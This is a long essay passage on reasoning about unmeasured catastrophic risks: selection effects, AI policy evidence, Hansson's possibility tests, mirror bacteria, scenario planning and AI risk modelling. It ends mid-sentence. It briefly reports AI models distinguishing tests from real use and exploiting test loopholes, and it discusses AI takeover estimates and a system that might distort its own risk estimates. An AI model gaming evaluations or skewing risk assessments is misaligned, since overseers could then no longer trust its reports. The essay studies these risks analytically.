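A record with no disasters is even harder to interpret when a disaster would have killed everyone who could read it. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence people can collect depends on their being there to collect it. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this effect as an objection to the collider safety case.

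Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. Half are safe, which means their inhabitants have a 99% chance of surviving some long period, and half are dangerous, with a 10% chance. At the end, people remain on 495 safe planets and 50 dangerous ones, and none of these 545 planets has an extinction in its history. If you treat your planet as a random one of the 545, your credence that it is dangerous should fall from 50% to 9%, so survival looks like good evidence of safety.

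Suppose there is only one planet. Whether it is safe or dangerous, anyone who asks will find that they have survived. Some philosophers conclude that survival is then no evidence either way, so the credence should stay at 50%. Others cite John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning applies to a species, because the prisoner was alive before the shooting started and none of us was alive when our species began.

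Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on survival. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth. If some natural process often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such destruction is rare. Selection effects matter much less for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses, such as plagues and most wars.

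### The evidence dilemma

Governments now face these problems with AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey by 96 experts, described an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the danger. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

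The 2026 edition also gives a reason to doubt that waiting will produce good evidence. AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The later laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, suggests that those safeguards may have prevented little at the time, but the companies had to decide before the results were available.

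The dispute over how much evidence to demand became prominent in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence will steer attention toward harms that are familiar and easy to measure. For example, researchers can easily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but have much more trouble detecting subtle bias in the words it associates with that group. Companies also control much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later hurt the company in court.

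The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Their example is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are wrong. By the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies were casting doubt on it. For many AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

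Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce rules that produce evidence, such as registering the largest models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They call the cost of some extra registration paperwork practically negligible. That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for the independent risk assessments they also propose.

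In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued for evidence-based policy. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That is narrower than demanding proof before any action. Casper and colleagues object that the proposals were vague and that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Readers should know about those ties, but the argument can still be sound. A drastic law can do a lot of damage if it targets the wrong danger, and it may be hard to repeal.

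*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a broad view of evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make a system misbehave. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This reasoning applies to the damage a weapon could do, but not to whether anyone will use it.

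The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues discuss include the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines online, disrupted 5 to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had known of such weaknesses for years, but by then the insecure design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so they largely agree with Casper's group on process regulation. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The two groups disagree more about costly restrictions imposed before the evidence is strong, and calling a policy "evidence-based" doesn't settle that disagreement. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*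 (2026) notes, two American administrations with sharply different views on regulation both told agencies to base policy on evidence.

### The case for measured risks

The best reason to favour measurable risks is that people can check whether spending on them did any good. If a ministry spends £10 million on hazard A and annual deaths fall from 100 to 70, auditors can see the difference within a few years. If deaths stay at 100, the ministry can cancel the programme and try another.

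Suppose the ministry spends the same money on hazard B, and its advisers say this has cut the annual chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of 20 years without one is 98% if the programme did nothing and 99% if it worked. Either way, the advisers can point to 20 quiet years and ask for more money. A useless programme could survive for decades, especially if the people who describe the danger most frighteningly also receive the funds.

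The benefit of spending on a hazard also depends on how much the spending reduces it, as well as on the hazard's size. Spending the £10 million on A saves about 30 lives a year. If spending it on B cuts B's chance by only 1%, it saves between 1 and 100 lives a year on average, depending on which estimate is right. A minister could reasonably choose A without believing that B is a small risk.

That is a reason to prefer measured risks when the likely benefits are similar, and to ask more of anyone who wants money for unmeasured ones. It doesn't justify counting B as zero. Spending on B can also be partly checked, just as an inspector can test a building's sprinklers without waiting for a fire. Auditors could test whether laboratories keep their doors sealed, or whether a disease-monitoring system detects a planted harmless sample. These tests would show whether the precautions work, but not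 how likely the disaster was without them.

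## How to judge an argument from mere possibility

If a danger can deserve attention before anyone has measured it, people need some way to decide which dangers to take seriously. It is easy to claim that a new technology might end in disaster, and usually nobody can prove that it won't. Hansson calls this a *mere possibility argument*, one that draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen:

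1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not come about.
3. Therefore, A should not come about.

For example, someone might argue against developing nanotechnology because it could lead to a new method of mind control. The same kind of argument can be made in favor of developing it, since it could also lead to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Hansson observes that enthusiasts and opponents both see how uncertain the other side's predictions are and play down the uncertainty in their own.

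Some arguments from mere possibility are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put it down anyway, because he could lose his life and has almost nothing to gain. A proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they could prove toxic after years of use, is different. The devices could also cure people more effectively than existing treatments.

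People can make an unlimited number of arguments from mere possibility. Almost anything you do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so could doing nothing, so this possibility can't help you choose. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, and against picking out the ones that support what you already believe. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), he writes that the risk of a biased selection is greatest when rich or passionate campaigners are active on only one side.

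### Two tests

The *test of alternative effects* is whether a technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Brain implants could let one person control another's behaviour, but they could also let disabled people move and feel again. Hansson's harder example is a flying robot the size of an insect. An army could use it to attack or to spy, and the spying might prevent wars if countries that know more about each other fight less. A critic could reply that terrorists might use such robots too, and a defender could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but the exchange is useful because it shows what each side assumes about weapons, intelligence and war.

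A possible benefit cancels a possible harm only if it is as plausible and as important, so the chance of a slightly better hearing aid wouldn't offset the chance of a plague. When two possibilities do cancel, they give us no reason to go ahead or to hold back.

The *test of alternative causes* is whether B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A. Some people oppose nanotechnology because it could open a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who don't. But such gaps already exist in sanitation, food and medicine, and any other useful technology would probably open another. The test also applies to hopes. Nanotechnology could make desalination cheap, but so could biotechnology. Until somebody outlines how one of them would do it, cheap desalination is at best a reason to fund research in general.

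### The five steps

Both tests rely on judgements of plausibility, and someone who knows nothing about a subject may find everything equally plausible. In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a longer procedure that brings in science first:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
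4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by asking how novel they are, whether their effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems such as ecosystems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from several possible futures, and look for an option that would be defensible in all of them.

Scientific evaluation can quickly rule out some frightening ideas. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, could turn all ordinary water into more of itself and kill everything on Earth. As Hansson recounts, its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist.

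Evidence can also give us good reason to reject a claim without conclusively disproving it. Studies have found no difference in autism rates between people who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and people who didn't, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Nobody can prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a single case of autism, but nobody can rule out that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine prevents it, either.

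The questions about seriousness mostly concern how bad a mistake could become before anyone corrected it. A manufacturer can withdraw a poisonous paint, but not a gas that has spread through the atmosphere and will stay there for a century. Novelty matters because it leaves people with little experience to draw on, but it can be hard to judge. The Large Hadron Collider's collisions seemed new until physicists pointed out that cosmic rays already produce collisions at least as energetic in nature.

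In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) proposes looking back on a decision from imagined futures and asking whether it could be defended, given what was known when it was made. This is different from avoiding regret. If a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire, the owner can still defend the purchase, because there could have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not having bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but can still defend that decision if a fire was unlikely and the money had important uses elsewhere. Hansson suggests finding, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If every option is indefensible in some future, the best choice is the one that is least indefensible in its worst case.

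Hansson prefers this procedure to choosing the option with the best average outcome, partly because people rarely defend a decision on those grounds afterwards. After a fatal accident, companies seldom say that the deaths were an acceptable part of a plan that was best overall. The observation is fair, but it might only show that companies are afraid of the public. People who use the procedure can also still disagree about what is defensible.

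### Pascal's mugging

None of this explains what to do about a possibility that is absurdly unlikely but would be enormous if it were real. The Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ estimates that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the chance of losing them all by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8,

or 100 million lives. (The FAQ gives ten billion, which is 100 times too many. The slip makes no difference to its argument, which would look equally compelling with either number, and that should make a reader a little uneasy.)

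Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Bostrom later retold it with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks you for £10 and promises to save 10^30 lives by magic in return. You put the chance that this is true at 1 in 10^24. Paying would then save a million lives on average, which is a bargain. If you make your estimate much lower, the stranger can promise more lives.

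One response is to give a promise less credence the more lives it offers to save. If you never give a promise to save N lives a probability above 1/N, paying saves at most one life on average. The economist Robin Hanson's reason for this is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others. But this approach might require you to dismiss good evidence that you were in such a position.

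You could also cap how much any outcome can matter, but near the cap you would hardly care whether a disaster killed a trillion people or a trillion trillion. Or you could treat all chances below, say, one in a million as zero. Then a country with 10,000 dams, each with just under a one-in-a-million chance of bursting this year, would ignore them all, although the chance that at least one bursts is about 1%. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory has some unattractive result. It requires people to chase tiny chances of huge gains, requires them to pass up huge gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or ranks options inconsistently.

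Hansson's test of alternative effects is more useful in practice. A different magician might kill 10^30 people *because* you paid, and nothing in the stranger's story makes that less plausible than his own threat. A threat can be dismissed this way only if no evidence supports it. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for a city, the mere possibility that the impact might do some good is no reason to ignore the warning.

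In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable extinction risk from AI. Price's principle might seem open to Pascal's mugging, because a big enough imagined disaster could then forbid almost anything. He admits this, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster aren't tiny.

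He is right about the estimates. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 0.38%, and if that is too high, the mistake is not the Pascalian one of relying on a minuscule probability. But the effect of any single grant or research project on the risk may well be tiny, and nobody can tell whether it lowers the risk by one part in 100 million or raises it by as much. Calculations like the FAQ's are least reliable when they depend on effects this small and uncertain.

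### Nordmann's objection

Some critics think people shouldn't spend so much time on remote possibilities. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses writers on nanotechnology of starting with an "if" and ending with a "then" that demands action now. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This conditional is true, but it commits nobody to anything today. In Nordmann's account, writers turn it into the claim that anyone who doubts the research now is complicit in murder.

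He finds a similar slide in the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, four years later. With a similar rate of progress, the minutes suggested, they might match natural speech by 2020. But the result depends on the curve. Adding the same number of bits each year gives about four words a minute by 2020, while multiplying by the same factor each year gives roughly 30,000. (In 2023 two American teams reported implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.)

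Nordmann also calls ethical concern a scarce resource. He thought ethicists neglected deep-brain stimulation, which was already affecting patients' moods, while they discussed machines that might read minds. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then how to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Hansson largely agrees about medicine, where personality changes are a known side effect of some brain surgery.

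The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in a passage that Hansson quotes, replied that some very unlikely events are bad enough to be worth preparing for. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which ones. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation on other grounds, arguing that it can reveal values and raise questions that people would otherwise miss. Nordmann similarly accepts that people can use imaginary futures to think about what they want, so long as they don't mistake them for forecasts. Price denies that we have to choose between addressing present and future harms from AI, since the same regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions can limit later ones, though he concedes that time and money are finite.

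In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of distant dangers distracts people from present ones. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about these harms than about catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this didn't recur in a later, larger experiment. The results are good evidence about public opinion just after reading a headline, but the experiments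 didn't measure how ethicists spend their working lives, which was more Nordmann's concern.

It is also hard to know in advance which futures are incredible. Nordmann criticised a 2006 essay in which Bostrom said it was important to consider that people might build human-level machine intelligence within 50 years. He accused Bostrom of moving from "we can't be sure it's impossible" to treating it as an even chance. About 20 years later, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, so thinking about the question early wasn't a waste of time. Nordmann was still right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely, and nobody has conquered ageing.

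### From possibility to mechanism

A possibility gains weight when someone can explain how it would happen and the explanation survives scrutiny. The Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ suggests asking three questions about future technologies: what capabilities physically possible technologies would provide, what safeguards are feasible, and in what strategic setting people would use the technologies.

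The engineer Eric Drexler uses the term *exploratory engineering* for designing something that nobody can yet build, relying only on established science and leaving wide margins wherever the numbers are uncertain. The design can be clumsy, because the aim is only to show that at least this much is possible.

Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 how a rocket could reach space. A rocket's change in speed depends on its exhaust speed and on how much heavier it is with fuel than without:

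change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass).

To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to change its speed by about 9.4 km a second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km a second, so the rocket must weigh about eight times as much full as empty, which is difficult but not absurd. Nobody could have predicted from this calculation that the Soviet Union would launch the first satellite in 1957, or that it would use a rocket developed as a missile.

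Exploratory engineering also doesn't show that people can find a way to build what it describes. Nordmann complains that writers on nanotechnology confuse what the laws of nature allow with what humans can make. The US National Research Council took a similar view in 2006 when it reviewed Drexler's proposals for building products molecule by molecule. It accepted that people could do the calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would eventually perform.

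Nuclear energy shows how much a mechanism can matter. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to think so. Experimenters in his laboratory were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released.

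Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of another route. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. One neutron would become two, then four, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

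Szilard didn't know whether such an element existed, and some of his early guesses were wrong. In 1933 his idea was a mere possibility, but it depended on a specific unknown that experiments could resolve. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In late 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split, and within months experimenters including Szilard found that the splitting releases neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford was right about the method he knew but extended his conclusion to every possible method.

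Szilard's chain reaction and polywater both involved a self-sustaining process, and both ideas lacked a crucial piece of evidence. Experiments later supplied that evidence for the chain reaction and refuted polywater. Because people remember Szilard and have mostly forgotten polywater, they can easily overestimate how often such ideas prove right. In 1933 it was reasonable to look for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, but not to assume that one existed.

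The fear of self-replicating nanomachines became less convincing in a different way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 2^36 machines, or nearly 69 billion, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of materials. Drexler warned that tough replicators might escape and consume living things, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

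In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler reconsidered the danger of runaway replicators. The doubling arithmetic was still correct, but they argued that manufacturers didn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for another factory, with fixed machinery that couldn't run wild because it depended on prepared chemicals and outside instructions. A machine able to forage and copy itself outdoors would be hard to build, would have to be built deliberately, and would have little commercial use. Phoenix and Drexler didn't rule the danger out, because somebody might still want such a machine as a weapon, but they thought an arms race with more ordinary products of nanotechnology was more pressing. Their revision came from thinking about safeguards and strategy, with little change in the physics of replication.

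### Mirror bacteria

The warning about mirror bacteria is a good test of Hansson's procedure because it concerns an organism that nobody has made. In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so.

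A search for possibilities on both sides turns up benefits of mirror bacteria as well as dangers. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and a mirror bacterium might produce them cheaply. Restrictions could also do harm by discouraging useful chemistry or driving research to places with less oversight. But a mirror bacterium could also cause an infection that immune systems miss and that spreads among people, animals and plants.

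Scientists can evaluate that fear by asking what a catastrophe would require. Someone would have to make a mirror bacterium, and it would have to find food, escape immune defences and spread. Finding food looks like the least likely step, since most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness. According to the warning, however, some nutrients have no handedness. Experiments suggest that immune systems respond weakly to some mirror molecules, but nobody has tested a whole mirror organism, because that would require making one. Researchers can safely study parts of the problem, such as how immune cells react to mirror molecules that can't reproduce. The argument is therefore incomplete, but far better supported than the one about polywater.

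The argument about mirror life also does well on the two tests. The main benefits don't cancel the possible harm, because they come from mirror molecules, many of which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Unlike ordinary epidemics, which will occur whatever anyone decides, a mirror epidemic can happen only if somebody builds the organism, because evolution can't produce it.

Few possibilities are more serious by Hansson's criteria. The organism would be new, would reproduce, and might persist indefinitely. It would also enter ecosystems where the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it.

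If governments allowed work to create mirror bacteria and one caused a catastrophe, their decision would be very hard to defend in 2050, given who had warned them and how many of the benefits they could have had without it. If they prevented the work and the bacteria would have been harmless, they would have delayed some science and perhaps some medicines, but they could still defend the decision based on what they knew at the time. A ban on all mirror chemistry would be much harder to defend, because patients would lose useful drugs and most of the banned work would have posed little danger.

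The responses so far mostly follow this pattern. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The WHO, the UN's scientific advisory board and RAND addressed the danger in 2026. RAND's researchers expect that some scientists may ignore the warnings, so a moratorium would help only if governments could also detect and deter them.

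Biologists have paused research before without abandoning it. In July 1974 they put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they resumed them under agreed safeguards after a conference the following February. Hansson thinks that decision was right, but warns that precautions can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Many countries kept lifelong bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men long after better tests had made the bans unnecessary. Anyone imposing a moratorium on mirror bacteria should therefore state what evidence would end it.

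The mirror ribosome is a harder case. It can't reproduce or infect anyone, and it could help make useful drugs, but it would remove one of the obstacles to building a living mirror cell. A research council deciding whether to fund one would need to know how much closer it would bring people to building such a cell, and whether chemists could make the same drugs without it.

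## Building scenarios and attaching numbers to them

To answer those questions, the council could write a scenario describing how a mirror ribosome might lead to an escaped mirror bacterium, including who would build on the work, what else they would need and who could stop them. The scenario might show, for example, that nobody is responsible for checking who buys the necessary materials.

### Kahn, Shell and war games

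Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, helped make scenarios a tool of military planning in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so Kahn wrote accounts of how one might begin. An officer who had planned only for a surprise attack had to consider a war that started by accident or grew out of a smaller one.

Pierre Wack developed scenario planning at the oil company Shell. In 1972 his team showed managers several possible futures, including one in which oil prices rose steeply because exporting countries held back supply. Some of those countries would soon be earning more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more. Wack wanted managers to separate events that were still uncertain from those already on their way. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can expect floods within days. The price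 of oil roughly quadrupled after October 1973, and Wack later wrote that Shell had reacted faster than its rivals. This is the best-known success of scenario planning, but the main account of it comes from the man who ran the project, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without it.

In a war game, people play the opposing sides, so the author of the scenario doesn't decide everything that happens. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that games at the US Naval War College had covered everything that happened in the Pacific war except kamikaze attacks. Organisers can also ignore a game's results. In a large American exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet, and the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

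In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published the results of 24 war games simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion failed in most of them, with heavy losses on every side. All 24 games relied on many of the same assumptions about weapons and strategy, so the share of failed invasions isn't a frequency probability. RAND has used role-play to study AI. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were.

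There is some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test using six real conflicts. People who acted out the conflicts predicted the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people who only read the descriptions. Six conflicts is a small sample, but the difference is large.

The evidence for written scenarios is weaker. Philip Tetlock asked experts to think through many possible futures for countries such as Canada, and many of the experts then gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. A few studies have compared companies that use scenario planning with companies that don't, and have found at most weak links with performance. Any such link may exist because successful companies have more money to spend on planning. It therefore seems reasonable to use scenarios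 to find gaps in a plan, but unwise to ask people how likely a scenario is when they have just written it.

### Convincing stories and long lists

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, even though it can't make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. This mistake is called the *conjunction error*. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

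Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

A reader who finds every step convincing could easily come away believing a story that is twice as likely to be false as true.

The opposite error is to reject a danger because each way it could happen is unlikely. If there are ten independent pathways to a disaster, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

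1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Someone who examined the pathways one at a time could dismiss all ten and overlook a danger with odds of about one in four.

People also fail to notice missing pathways. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. They attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Other people saw a diagram with several major causes removed, so their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but they said 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

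Both calculations depend on how the events are related. The chance that at least one of the ten pathways happens would be 3% if they could only happen together, and 30% if no two could happen together. In the five-step scenario, each 80% figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the figures were estimates for each step on its own, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 80%.

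The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in 2021 to estimate the risk that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070. He gave his six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures and five to the last raises the result to about 13%, so modest disagreements about every step can more than double the answer. The chain covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, so an estimate of the total risk has to add the others.

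### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want some people to write AI disaster scenarios routinely and others to judge how likely those scenarios are. They call this process *dark speculation*. It begins by dividing catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows".

One group writes a detailed scenario of an event that no one had imagined before. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. They also keep track of real events. The first group combines the estimates, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

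The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. Under a federal insurance programme, it has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a particular morning, but not how likely the attack is. Losses are easier to estimate because an insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers nearby. The scenario's detail helps with that estimate but makes likelihood harder to judge. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner on that morning is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to decide on a broader class of attacks and estimate the chance of one of those.

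Carpenter and colleagues compare an estimate that includes imagined events with one based mainly on past losses. The fuller estimate of the average yearly loss from catastrophes is

(rate × average loss for observed events) + (rate × average loss for imagined events).

They assume that an analyst who doesn't speculate still notices a share π of the imagined losses. That analyst's estimate is lower by

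(1 − π) × rate × average loss for imagined events.

Suppose past disasters cost an average of $200 million a year, and underwriters think an imagined disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. That adds $500 million a year, bringing the estimate to $700 million. An analyst who notices only a fifth of that $500 million would estimate $300 million.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that this gap exists whenever the analyst misses part of the imagined losses. They also prove that the analyst will understate how much losses could vary, and that speculation helps most in the early rounds, before casual observers have caught up.

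The main result is nearly true by definition, because "bias" in the proof means distance from the fuller estimate, not from the true risk. If the imagined disaster really has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the true total is $250 million a year. The analyst who didn't speculate is then wrong by $50 million, and the one who did by $450 million.

The proofs therefore support the fuller estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in estimates of losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. They also accept that a casual analyst might do better than anxious underwriters who exaggerate. The Poland experiment is a reason to doubt that errors in estimates of likelihood would average out. An underwriter who misprices an imagined AI disaster may also never receive a claim that would reveal the mistake, whereas car insurers soon find out when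 they have set the wrong price.

One version of the mathematics also understates the drawbacks of detail. It accounts for the extra work of writing longer scenarios and for the more precise loss estimates they give, but it doesn't reduce a scenario's likelihood as events are added.

Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat disasters as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. They warn that attackers could learn from published scenarios, and that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the scenarios people had already imagined, so some might have to stay secret.

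The proposal is still worth trying. Asking people who didn't write the story to make the estimates is a sensible precaution against the conjunction error. A detailed scenario can also reveal a point where someone could prevent the disaster, which is valuable even if nobody can say how likely the disaster is.

### Current models of AI risk

Most people who model AI risk also try to combine scenarios with numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Touzet and colleagues complain that researchers often do only one of these. Researchers who skip the scenarios tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure, such as a model's score on a test, and a scenario with no estimates doesn't help anyone decide whether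 a safeguard is worth its cost.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a fairly complete version, which they have applied mainly to cyberattacks. They estimate how many groups attempt a type of attack, how often each group tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They first do this for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate what AI would change. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

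| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of completing the first step | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of completing the second step | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of completing the third step | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage a year | $24 million | $63 million |

The expected damage is more than two and a half times as large, even though no single number has risen by more than half. A researcher who tested AI on only one of the steps would miss most of that increase.

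Experts supply many of the inputs because there are few records of harm caused by AI. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts discuss their disagreements and then give a final estimate privately. A computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, shows how the experts' uncertainty about each input affects the total. The result might be a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year.

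Few experts understand both AI and a particular danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the methodology paper, uses nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of AI's effect in one scenario. Language models produced estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible ones.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues see promise in some recent evidence that language models' risk estimates correlate closely with people's. But if a model's estimates were all ten times too high, they would still correlate perfectly with an accurate expert's. Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also somewhat circular, especially if a more capable system could recognise what the estimates were for and distort them.

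A more technical problem is that most current models treat their inputs as independent. Say an attack has three steps, and experts are evenly split between thinking that a new AI system is good at this kind of work, with a 90% chance of completing each step, and thinking that it is bad at it, with a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But a system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The correct answer is

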